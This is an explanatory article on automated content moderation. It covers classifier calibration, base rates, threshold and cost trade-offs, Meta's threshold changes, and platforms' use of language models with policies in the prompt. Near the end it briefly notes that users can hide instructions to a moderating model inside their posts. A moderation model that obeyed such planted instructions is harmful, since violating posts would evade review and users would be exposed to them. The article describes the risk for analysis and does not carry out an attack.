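A score is calibrated if it matches a real frequency. If a model for weapon sales is well calibrated, 72 of every 100 videos that score 0.72 offer a weapon. The prop maker's video, which shows a replica pistol, is one of the 28 that don't.

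A classifier's raw score seldom matches the probability that a post breaks a rule, largely because training data contains a far higher share of violations than live traffic does. Suppose half the posts in a training set are hateful and the model is calibrated on that set, so that nine in ten posts scoring 0.9 are hateful. On Twitter, where 0.29% of tweets are hateful, there are about 344 harmless tweets for every hateful one. If the model otherwise behaves as it did in training, every nine hateful tweets that score 0.9 come with about 344 harmless ones, so the chance that such a tweet is hateful is about 2.6%.

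To correct the raw scores, a team takes a sample of live posts from each range of scores, has people label them, and replaces the raw score with the share of posts in that range labelled as violations. This requires enough labelled posts in every range. It also requires accurate labels. If the reviewers misread a dialect, the calibrated score will repeat their error while appearing precise. The platform decides separately which scores should lead to enforcement.

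### Context, satire and reclaimed slurs

A text classifier normally works from the words of a post and perhaps a few facts about it. A comedian who imitates a bigot uses the bigot's words, and so does a journalist who quotes him. Tonneau and colleagues found that models gave high scores to tweets that quoted or mentioned hate speech without expressing it. In interviews by Winder and colleagues, platforms often stressed that a word can be acceptable in one group and abusive in another, and the large ones said they still needed human moderators to work out intent.

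Reclaimed slurs are a difficult case. These are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often to show affection or pride. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether the difficulty goes away when members of the group do the labelling. They recruited 21 annotators, each from a community that has reclaimed one of three English slurs. The annotators labelled 100 texts for each slur, including whether they would report each text as hate speech.

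The annotators disagreed widely. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs. Agreement on whether to report a text was only slightly higher when the annotators assumed that its author belonged to the community (0.18) than when they assumed the author was an outsider (0.15).

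The researchers then compared the answers with the scores of Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool. For two of the three slurs, the scores were closer to the answers annotators gave when they assumed an outsider had written the text. The study was small, and its participants came from networks of AI researchers. They were not trained on a common set of instructions, and such training would probably have raised agreement. Still, the study casts doubt on the idea that a platform could settle such cases simply by hiring labellers from the right group, because the judgement depends heavily on who the speaker is, and often neither the labeller nor the model has that information.

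### Uneven accuracy across languages

Tonneau and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of how well hate speech classifiers work on ordinary posts. They started with all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022 and sampled 540,000 in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's hateful conduct policy. The team then tried several publicly available classifiers and kept the best one for each language.

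None of the systems could find most of the hate speech without also flagging a lot of harmless material. GPT-5.1, a large language model from late 2025, had the same problem when the team asked it to judge the tweets. Results were worst in the non-European languages. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful, meaning they contained swearing or aggression not aimed at a protected group.

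The classifiers were better at ranking tweets, with about half of all hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets, 2,900 of them hateful, the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets would include roughly 1,450 hateful ones, or about one in 22. A platform that removed all 32,000 would mostly be removing acceptable posts, but a reviewer reading them would find hate speech about 16 times as often as by reading tweets at random.

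The amount of labelled data only partly explains the gap between languages. English has the most, yet the classifiers did worse on it than on several other European languages, possibly because English tweets come from many countries with different insults and targets. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier study of tweets from the same day, warned that treating a language as a single unit can hide differences between the countries that share it. It also found that the standard academic test sets greatly overstate how well classifiers do on real posts, especially in non-European languages. A company that relies on published test results may therefore not notice how weak its model is in Arabic or Indonesian.

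These figures cover one day on one platform. The company's internal models may have been better than the public ones, since they could use information that outsiders lack, such as an account's history.

When developers lack examples in one language, they sometimes translate them from another. Tech Coalition members built a Korean-language classifier to detect grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them. They labelled more than four million lines of chat and translated them from English. Early results were promising, but the developers reported that cultural nuances were hard to capture. Translated English chats may not reflect how Korean groomers write.

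### Speech that changes after training

A classifier's settings stay fixed after training, but language keeps changing. Users invent new words and spellings, some of them to avoid detection, and old words change their meaning. Chance and colleagues recount that the anti-gay slur in their study was common in mainstream American entertainment in the early 2000s and became much less acceptable in the 2010s. A model trained on posts from the earlier period would have treated many uses of it as normal.

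This loss of accuracy over time is called drift. It is easy to miss because the model's scores look as confident as before. To detect it, platforms regularly sample live posts, have people label them, and compare the labels with the model's scores. If only 70% of posts that score 0.9 turn out to be violations, the team has to recalibrate the model or retrain it on newer examples.

Changes to the rules have a similar effect. When Meta decided in 2025 to allow more speech, some posts that its reviewers had labelled as violations no longer broke the rules, and a model trained on the old labels would have kept flagging similar ones. Platforms may also be unable to find out why a model goes wrong. Winder and colleagues write that privacy rules often require platforms to delete data after a certain time, so the examples that caused an error may no longer exist.

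### Reading pictures, words and sound together

Some posts are harmful only because of how their parts combine. The caption "Meet our new neighbours" and a photograph of rats are each harmless, but together, in a group about a new refugee hostel, they are an attack on people. Separate classifiers might give both low scores, such as 0.03 for the text and 0.05 for the picture, and no sensible rule based on those two scores would catch the post.

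Multimodal models process the parts of a post together. Separate components convert the picture, the text and, for video, the sound into lists of numbers. A further layer combines these lists into a single score, so training can adjust it to combinations that matter. This requires examples whose labels apply to the whole post. Vendors often label video frame by frame, which gives them many labels per file but can separate an image from the sentence that explains it.

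Between 2022 and 2025, the number of Tech Coalition members using image classifiers to find child abuse material rose from 13 to 41, and the number using video classifiers rose from 4 to 32, although the group also gained members. These classifiers can find new abuse images, which matching cannot. To judge the post with the rats and the refugee hostel, even a good multimodal model would need information about which group it appeared in.

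### Signals from accounts

For spam and fake accounts, the content often matters less than the behaviour around it. "Hi, is this still available?" is an ordinary message. If an account that is one day old sends it to 3,000 sellers in an hour, it is almost certainly spam. The useful signals are numbers that no single post contains:

- how old the account is and how fast it posts;
- how many other accounts use the same device or internet address;
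- how often people reject its friend requests or block it;
- how many unconnected accounts have posted the same link within the past hour.

A classifier can take such numbers as input, just as it takes words. The numbers work in every language and are harder to disguise, since a spammer can easily reword a message but would struggle to reach thousands of people while behaving like someone who writes to five.

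Platforms also use users' behaviour to look for more serious abuse. Of the 57 companies in the Tech Coalition's survey, 34 identified accounts that behaved suspiciously in connection with child exploitation. One member is testing a system that gives livestreams a risk score based on facts about the session, such as whether the user is trying to stay anonymous, so that staff can look at the stream before any abuse gets worse.

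There is some evidence that platforms find scams easier to deal with than hate speech. In a sample studied by Tonneau and colleagues, scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely than comparable neutral tweets to have disappeared five months after posting, while for hate speech the difference was close to zero. The study could not establish how Twitter found the scams, and the company may simply have put more effort into them.

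Behavioural signals produce their own mistakes. Someone whose dog has run away may open an account, join 30 local groups and post the same photograph and phone number in all of them within ten minutes. Her account is new and posts very fast, so a model that scores only behaviour can mistake her for a spammer because it does not consider what the post says.

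## How is the line between leaving up and taking down set?

A platform chooses a threshold, the classifier score above which it automatically takes a set action. If the threshold is slightly too low, the platform keeps making the same mistake on similar posts, whereas a reviewer's misjudgment affects only one post. Raising the threshold spares more innocent posts but leaves up more violations, and this tradeoff depends heavily on how rare violations are.

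### Why rare violations cause so many mistakes

Take a platform that receives a billion posts a day, of which 0.1%, or one million, break a rule. Its classifier catches 80% of the violations. It also removes 0.1% of the innocent posts, a share known as the false positive rate. A day's removals then look like this:

- violating posts removed: 80% of 1,000,000, or 800,000;
- innocent posts removed: 0.1% of 999,000,000, or 999,000;
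- precision: 800,000 out of 1,799,000, or about 44%.

The classifier wrongly removes only one in every 1,000 innocent posts, but more than half of its removals are mistakes because innocent posts outnumber violations 999 to 1. To reach 90% precision while catching 80% of violations, the platform could wrongly remove at most about 89,000 posts a day, or one innocent post in 11,000 (a false positive rate of about 0.009%).

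Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the classifier stays the same:

| Share of posts that break the rule | Violations removed | Innocent posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000,000 | 990,000 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | 999,000 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 999,900 | 7% |

A model that works well on a common problem such as spam would therefore be useless against a rare one. Precision can also fall when a platform becomes cleaner, because there are fewer violations to find among the same number of innocent posts.

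The difference between 999,000 and 89,000 wrongful removals a day is about 910,000 posts. One person checking 720 posts a shift would need more than three years of daily shifts to review them.

### What a higher threshold gives up

In practice, a platform can't cut its false positive rate elevenfold just by raising the threshold, because a higher threshold also lets more violations through. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, illustrated this in a podcast interview with Joe Rogan in January 2025. According to the transcript in Speak AI's *#2255*, he said that a classifier for drug sales might catch 20% of the bad content if the company required 99% confidence, and 60% if it required 90%. To catch 90%, it might have to accept a precision of 80 or 85%. He was making up round numbers, but they show the pattern. Applied to the million violations a day above, they give:

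| Precision | Violations removed | Violations left up | Innocent posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200,000 | 800,000 | about 2,000 |
| 90% | 600,000 | 400,000 | about 67,000 |
| 80–85% | 900,000 | 100,000 | 159,000–225,000 |

Each step down in the threshold removes more innocent posts per additional violation than the one before. Going from 99% to 90% removes one more innocent post for every six additional violations, and the next step removes one for every two or three.

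If the scores are calibrated, a post that scores exactly 90% has a one in ten chance of being removed by mistake. A 90% setting also removes posts that score 95 or 99%, so fewer than one in ten of all removals would be mistakes. Zuckerberg missed this difference when he used "confidence" and "precision" as if they were the same thing, as did Deseret News (2025) when it explained a 90% setting as a one in ten chance of error. If the scores are not calibrated, the setting is a poor guide to the error rate until someone checks a sample.

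For hate speech, the trade-off is much worse than in Zuckerberg's example, because even the highest-scoring tweets in the test by Tonneau and colleagues were often not hateful.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Elkan (2001) worked out the general rule for such decisions in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. For moderation, the rule uses three quantities: the probability *p* that a post breaks the rule, the harm from removing an innocent post (C_wrong) and the harm from leaving up a violation (C_miss). In this simple version, correct decisions do no harm.

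If the platform removes the post, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the post was innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_wrong. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Removal is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which gives:

*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%.

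A platform might decide that wrongly removing a comment as an insult is nine times as bad as missing a real insult, because an unpleasant comment does little damage and people resent having a joke between friends removed. It should then remove a comment only if the probability that it breaks the rules is above 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. For an advertisement that may be selling counterfeit pills, which can kill, the platform might decide that a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the comment and the advertisement each have a 50% chance of breaking the rules, the platform should leave the comment up and remove the advertisement.

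Because the threshold is low, most borderline removals are wrong. Of the posts with a 10% chance of being pill advertisements, nine in ten are something else, such as a pharmacist's warning about counterfeits. Removing them is still the right choice given the assumed harm of each kind of mistake. Elkan makes the general point that it can be rational to treat something as true even though it is probably false.

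The costs also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% on an honest one. It puts the cost of annoying an honest customer and the benefit of stopping a fraud at $20 each. The bank should then refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. Audience size matters in the same way, since a missed violation does more harm if a million people see it. Twitter's removals in 2022 did not fit this pattern. Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets with more early likes and replies were, if anything, less likely to disappear, and that violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate. Hateful tweets were so rare in the sample that the study could have missed small differences.

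Harsher actions need higher thresholds because mistakes harm the user more. Zuckerberg told Rogan that people had lost their WhatsApp accounts because Meta had wrongly acted against a linked Facebook account. If wrongly banning an account is 30 times as bad as wrongly removing a post, and missing a pill advertisement is still 9 times as bad, the threshold for a ban is 30 / (30 + 9), or 77%. A post that scores 40% would then come down, but its author would keep the account. The audience also matters. Meta still proactively hides bullying from teenagers, although it has largely stopped looking for it on behalf of adults.

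The harm of removing a joke and the harm of leaving up an insult can't be measured in the same unit, so the numbers in the rule are policy judgements. Companies can avoid stating them by setting a target for precision and catching as many violations as possible within it. Son, Baek and colleagues (2022) suggest using the precision of human reviewers as the minimum in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, a paper from the video chat company Hyperconnect. A precision target is easier to check, but it still implies a judgement about how bad each mistake is. With a 90% target for every rule, a wrongly removed joke counts the same as a wrongly removed overdose warning.

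Many platforms buy scores from outside services, which complicates the choice. A service might score an image separately for children, weapons and violence, and leave the customer to combine the scores. In an example from Son and colleagues, a platform for children removes an image if it shows a child together with either a weapon or violence. That rule needs three thresholds because the scores are often not calibrated, so 0.42 may be high enough to count for one category but too low for another. Their method tries to find the combination that catches the most violations at a given precision, and runs in a few seconds. When the rules change, the platform can adjust the combination without retraining a model.

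### Bands of scores

Platforms divide the scores into bands so that they can take milder actions than removal. Facebook said in 2021 that it automatically removed posts for hate speech only above a high threshold. When it was less sure, it could reduce a post's distribution or send the post to a reviewer, and it could stop recommending groups and pages that regularly posted such material.

The cost rule shows where these bands come from. Suppose reduced distribution prevents 70% of the harm a violation would do, but costs an innocent author only 30% as much as removal, because followers can still see the post and the account gets no strike. With the costs from the two examples above, the cheapest action for each range of probabilities is:

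| Action | Possible insult | Possible pill advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | below 79% | below 5% |
| Reduce distribution | 79–95% | 5–21% |
| Remove | above 95% | above 21% |

The middle band, where posts stay up with reduced distribution, exists only because reducing distribution is assumed to hurt authors less than it protects viewers. If it harmed authors 70% as much as removal does, it would never be the least harmful option. People who think losing an audience is nearly as bad as losing the post should therefore oppose having a middle band.

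A platform can also send a post to a human reviewer. If reviewers always decide correctly and each review counts as a loss of 0.5 on the same scale, review is the best choice for posts with a 50% to about 92% chance of being insults. On a large platform, that range may contain far more posts than reviewers can handle, in which case the platform has to narrow it and leave more decisions to software.

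There is also a threshold at the lower end. Son and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a model. For posts that users have reported, the model removes the clearest violations and reviewers get the rest. For new posts, the model identifies the clearly harmless ones so that reviewers can skip them. If the lower threshold is too lax, violations stay up unreviewed and leave no record of a mistake.

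Staff can estimate the effects of a new threshold before introducing it. *QUEST* (2021), a paper on simulating review queues, gives the example of changing the threshold for a violation score. The simulation tracks how long each item waits, how many views it gets while waiting, whether it breaks the rules and how severe the violation is. Its estimates are only as accurate as its assumptions about future posts, which can suddenly become wrong in a crisis.

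### Lowering the threshold in wartime

Meta's software normally hid a comment when it was 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta halved this threshold to 40% across a swath of the Middle East and later lowered it to 25% for the Palestinian territories, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office that cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reported that a Meta spokesperson attributed the second reduction to more comments from Palestinians breaking the rules, and said the lower threshold brought results into line with other regions.

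By the cost rule, a threshold of 80% means that wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as missing a violation. At 25%, missing a violation is three times as bad. But the change may have been less drastic than that, because the base rate had probably risen too. Elkan also shows how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. If the share of violating comments rose from 0.5% to 2.5%, a comment that the software still scored at 40% would have a 77% chance of being a violation, so the 40% threshold would be almost as strict as the old 80% one. For the 25% threshold to be equally strict, the odds that a comment breaks the rules would have to rise twelvefold.

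The correction is valid only if innocent comments look the same as they did before, which is doubtful in a war. News reports, expressions of grief and eyewitness accounts share many words and images with incitement. Ynetnews also reported that Meta's systems had trouble with Hebrew and the Palestinian dialect of Arabic.

Meta also lowered the thresholds for removing posts from Israel and Gaza under four of its policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence. One of the posts it removed was an Instagram video that appeared to show dead and injured children after a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, found that software had removed the video and rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, without human review of either decision. Meta restored the video with a warning screen, and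 the board agreed with that outcome. According to PBS, the thresholds were still below their earlier levels on 11 December, two months after Meta introduced what it called a temporary measure.

### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta moved its thresholds in the opposite direction, toward removing less. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), the video announcing the change, Zuckerberg said that the company would stop scanning for every kind of violation and focus its filters on illegal content and severe violations. It would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them, and it would require much higher confidence before removing anything. He called this a tradeoff and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

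The video drew more attention for announcing the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States than for the new filter settings. Zuckerberg told Rogan that the settings would do far more to reduce mistakes, because fact-checkers had looked at only a very small share of posts.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, gave other classifiers additional signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Excluding large-scale spam attacks, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day.

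Meta took down 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Removals for bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million over the same period. Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025. By the summer the reduction was more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

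The prevalence of most kinds of violation hardly changed. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, as described earlier, and again in the third quarter. The clearest increase was in violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
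| Second quarter 2025 | Higher again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Reviewers labelled the samples differently after new training |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

By mid-2026, roughly one in 500 views was of violent content, about three times the share before the change. Meta attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its effort to make fewer mistakes. It then took steps to counter the rise, including better guidance on enforcement.

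### Fewer mistakes, or less enforcement?

Supporters of the change think Meta is correcting a real problem. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and pointed to reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would apply the looser approach to everyone, not just people discussing heated topics in American politics.

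Critics say Meta makes fewer mistakes simply because it removes less. SMEX, a digital rights group, called the drop in mistakes a by-product of looking for fewer violations. Social Media Today made the same argument and noted that Meta's proactive detection of bullying had fallen by 20% over three quarters.

Meta's own figures partly support the critics. The company put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, so roughly one removal in ten was still a mistake. If the US error rate also went from one or two in ten to about one in ten, it fell by half at most, and a 75% drop in the number of mistakes would mean that removals had fallen by at least half. The comparison is rough because the later precision figures are global and may not cover the same kinds of removal as the December estimate. Engadget noted that Meta had not explained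 how it calculated the initial 50% reduction.

Prevalence is also a poor measure of how much more harm people saw. Meta relaxed its rules on topics such as immigration and gender at the same time, and a post that the new rules allow no longer counts as a violation, however many people see it. The prevalence of hateful conduct could therefore stay flat while users saw more posts that the old rules would have banned. For bullying, prevalence includes only cases that reviewers can judge without context, according to Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*. It therefore misses much of the abuse between people who know each other.

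Outside counts have different weaknesses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that targeted hate in comments aimed at American lawmakers rose from 6,900 comments to more than 30,000 after the change, and bullying from 15,700 to 39,900, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Both claims can be true, because abuse of a few hundred politicians could rise fourfold without noticeably changing an average over all the views on Facebook. The number of abusive comments can also rise because politics has become more heated, regardless of where the threshold for removal is set.

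To isolate the effect of the thresholds, Meta would have to keep the old ones for a random group of users and compare that group with users under the new ones over the same weeks. Its published reports instead compare successive quarters, during which the company changed its thresholds, rules and reviewer training.

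## What have large language models changed?

Conventional classifiers learn a rule from labelled examples. A large language model has been trained on so much text that it can follow written instructions, so a platform can give it the written policy and a post, and it returns a label. When the policy changes, staff edit the text instead of building a new training set. Platforms use these models to find violations, and at Meta the models also do much of the work that human reviewers used to do.

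### Putting the policy in the prompt

A prompt is the text that a language model receives. For the prop maker's video, it could contain the title and transcript, a request for a one-word answer and this policy: "Remove posts that offer a firearm for sale. Allow toys, replicas and film props." The classifier described earlier gave the video 0.72 for weapon sales because it showed a gun, a price and a phone number. That classifier would need many labelled videos of replicas to learn the exception, while the prompt states it in one sentence. The word "replica" in the transcript may be enough for the language model to return "allowed". If the platform later bans realistic replicas, staff can delete "replicas" from the policy, and the same video can get the opposite label that afternoon.

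Researchers call this approach policy-as-prompt, a term from the Spotify paper *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025). When the guidelines change, a conventional classifier's training labels go out of date, and relabelling the data is often impractical.

| | Conventional classifier | Language model with the policy in its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | Thousands of labelled posts | The written policy |
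| To change the rule | Label new posts and retrain | Edit the text |
| Cost per post | Low | High |
| Typical weakness | Outdated or unrepresentative examples | Sensitivity to wording |

Platforms can now download models built to apply moderation policies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two that take a policy and a piece of content and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. A video game forum could use one to find posts about cheating, for example, without first collecting thousands of them. The models were instead trained to apply policies in general. To build the internal tool they are based on, OpenAI rewarded a model for matching experts' judgements on many labelling tasks.

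OpenAI recommends the approach for new or fast-changing harms, for subtle cases and for platforms with few training examples. It also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, so a platform with years of labelled spam has little reason to replace its spam classifier.

A language model can also return a score, which the platform can compare with a threshold as before. The software asks the model a yes-or-no question and reads the numbers the model computes for "yes" and "no" before it picks one. If those numbers are *a* and *b*, the score is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). For example, if *a* is 2.0 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.82. Like any other raw score, it needs calibrating against labelled posts before the platform treats it as a probability.

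### Small models that follow a policy

A model may make little use of the policy in its prompt and rely on what it has already learned about, say, hate speech. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to prevent this. The researchers showed the model the same posts many times, with different policies and contradictory labels. A post might break a strict policy and comply with a lenient one, so the model could get both labels right only by using the policy text.

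The method needs policies that leave little room for interpretation. The team wrote each policy in two differently worded versions and had a labelling tool based on GPT-4 apply both to the same posts. People then looked only at the posts where the labels differed and rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity. They repeated this until the two versions produced closely matching labels. Each policy then got four variants, from permissive to very strict, and some got further variants with small changes, such as covering one fewer protected group.

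The resulting model, CoPE, has nine billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which makes it about 1% of the size of the leading models, according to the paper. The table compares it with GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024. F1 combines precision and recall in one number that is high only if both are high.

| Type of content | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
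|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, public test set | 80% | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% |

All but one of these test sets were the team's own, and the tests covered only American English. The figures are also a poor guide to precision on live traffic. If half the posts in the first hate speech test were violations, CoPE wrongly flagged about 11.5% of the harmless ones. On Twitter, where 0.29% of tweets were hateful, only about 2% of flagged tweets would be hate speech at that error rate. A small policy-following model can narrow down what a platform looks at, but it can't safely remove posts from the whole stream by itself.

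Chakrabarti and colleagues used only policies that a reader can apply from the text alone, leaving out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. This makes the test cleaner, but it excludes satire, misinformation and much of the dispute over reclaimed slurs, which are among the cases where platforms most want help.

### Running a large model on 2.5% of the videos

Large models cost too much to run on every post. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that companies often pay cents for each request to a leading model. At one cent per video, checking the 464 million videos that users uploaded to TikTok each day in the second quarter of 2026 would cost about $1.7 billion a year. TikTok spent $2 billion on all its trust and safety work in 2025. A company that runs its own model would pay less, but it would still need a great deal of hardware.

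Speed is also a problem. Chakrabarti and colleagues put the limit for real-time filtering at 100 milliseconds, and even CoPE, which was designed to be fast, has a stated response time of up to 200. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by engineers at Google, conclude that platforms typically reserve language models for grey areas such as sarcasm and use smaller models for the rest.

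*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok built such a cascade for video, with a router stage and a ranker stage.

The router keeps a bank of "seed" videos, typical examples of high-risk content. Software picks some by grouping similar videos, and annotators choose others by hand. The router represents each new video's content as a list of numbers, compares that list with those of the seeds, and sends videos that resemble a seed to the ranker. This works like hash matching, except that it looks for similar content instead of copies. When a new problem appears, staff can add seeds without training a model. In TikTok's test, the router filtered out 97.5% of the traffic.

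The ranker is a multimodal language model that takes a video's visual features and a question about a particular type of violation, and answers yes or no. The software converts the answer to a score with the formula above. To build the ranker, TikTok trained an existing model further on 300,000 examples, split equally among general questions about images, video descriptions and labelled moderation cases.

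The company tested the ranker on 50,000 videos that had passed the router:

| Model | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Conventional multimodal classifier | 36.81 |
| Language model without fine-tuning | 31.32 |
| Language model fine-tuned on video descriptions | 36.71 |
| Language model fine-tuned on moderation cases as well | 61.29 |

The language model did worse than the conventional classifier until TikTok trained it on labelled cases, although it needed only 2% as many as the classifier. The model scored slightly lower with a definition of the violation in its prompt (60.84) than without one. The system seems to depend more on its examples than on written policy, so a change to a rule might still require new labels.

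In live tests on 12 types of violation, automated actions rose by an average of 41%, ranging from 22% to 66%. Precision improved by 19%. Computing cost 1.5% of what it would have if the large model had processed every video. On the rough estimate above, that would cut the annual cost from $1.7 billion to about $25 million.

The ranker can't catch violations that the router filters out. The paper lists this risk of missed detection as a limitation, and its F1 scores don't measure it because the test videos had all passed the router. Recall for the whole cascade is the router's recall multiplied by the ranker's. If the router passes on 80% of violations and the ranker catches 75% of those, the cascade catches 60%, and even with a perfect ranker it would catch only 80%. The most likely misses are new kinds of violation that don't resemble any seed.

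A platform can estimate these misses by having people check a random sample of the dropped videos, but violations among them are rare. If one in 10,000 dropped videos broke a rule, TikTok would miss about 45,000 violations a day at its 2026 volume, and a sample of 10,000 would contain only one on average. The platform may still catch a violation later if users report the video or it suddenly becomes popular.

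OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its own products. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out the relevant material and a reasoning model examines it. Even so, safety reasoning has accounted for as much as 16% of total computing in some launches.

### How much the wording matters

A written policy is easy to change, but small changes can have unintended effects. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 user requests for music playlists, which moderators had labelled by type of violation. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, several versions of the same policies. Versions with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and long-winded ones the lowest. Two versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate on average, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but they labelled some of the same requests differently,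 which comparing the averages alone would not have shown.

Other changes alter which kind of mistake a model makes. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared four models under an original prompt, a prompt that swapped the letters for the two answers, and a reworded policy. These are some of its results, with the share of harmless items flagged first and the share of violations missed second:

| Model and test | Original prompt | Answer letters swapped | Policy reworded |
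|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B on Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on XSTest | 21% / 0% | 16% / 3% | 24% / 0% |

Swapping the letters turned Gemma from a model that mostly flagged too much into one that missed almost half the violations. Qwen hardly changed. The three models in the table date from 2024. Larger, newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes, but a platform needs to test its own prompt to find out.

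Clearer definitions don't always help. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested eight language-model systems on texts with reclaimed slurs that Chance and colleagues had collected. Only systems that received their policy in the prompt could be steered. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions. Users might therefore get a better-sounding explanation while their posts are still wrongly removed.

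Relying on past cases as well as rules can reduce this sensitivity. In *Case as Judge* (2026), software looks up earlier posts similar to the new one, and each sufficiently similar post counts as a vote for its own label. To change the policy, staff relabel the stored cases. This avoids the wording problem but brings back some of the labelling work. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, instead gave models the rules together with the five most similar past cases. The cases generally improved one model's decisions. The other model often flagged more or fewer posts without getting better at telling violations from harmless posts.

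Platforms face further obstacles in controlling a model by prompt. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that a model puts its developer's instructions above those of the platform using it, so the platform's policy is only one of several sets of instructions the model follows. Users can also hide instructions to the model in their posts. Neumann, Turk and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions, partly because software cannot take responsibility for an outcome. They also fear that volunteer moderators who no longer apply their community's rules will lose the knowledge they need to revise them.

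It can be hard to tell whether a wrong decision came from the policy text, the model or the combination of the two. Palla and colleagues suggest recording every change to a prompt and the reason for it, much as programmers track changes to code. They also warn that companies may start to prefer rules that models can apply easily over rules that suit their users.

### Meta's shift in 2026

Meta was using language models in moderation before 2026. In May 2025 it said they were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas, according to the public radio station WYSU (2025). In March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models.

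Meta gave several results from early tests:

- the systems found and stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, which no review team had caught before;
- they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes;
- user reports of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%;
- views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

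Meta also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta compares a model with its most experienced reviewers before the model makes real decisions, and deploys it only if it consistently does better than current methods. People still write the policies and make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account.

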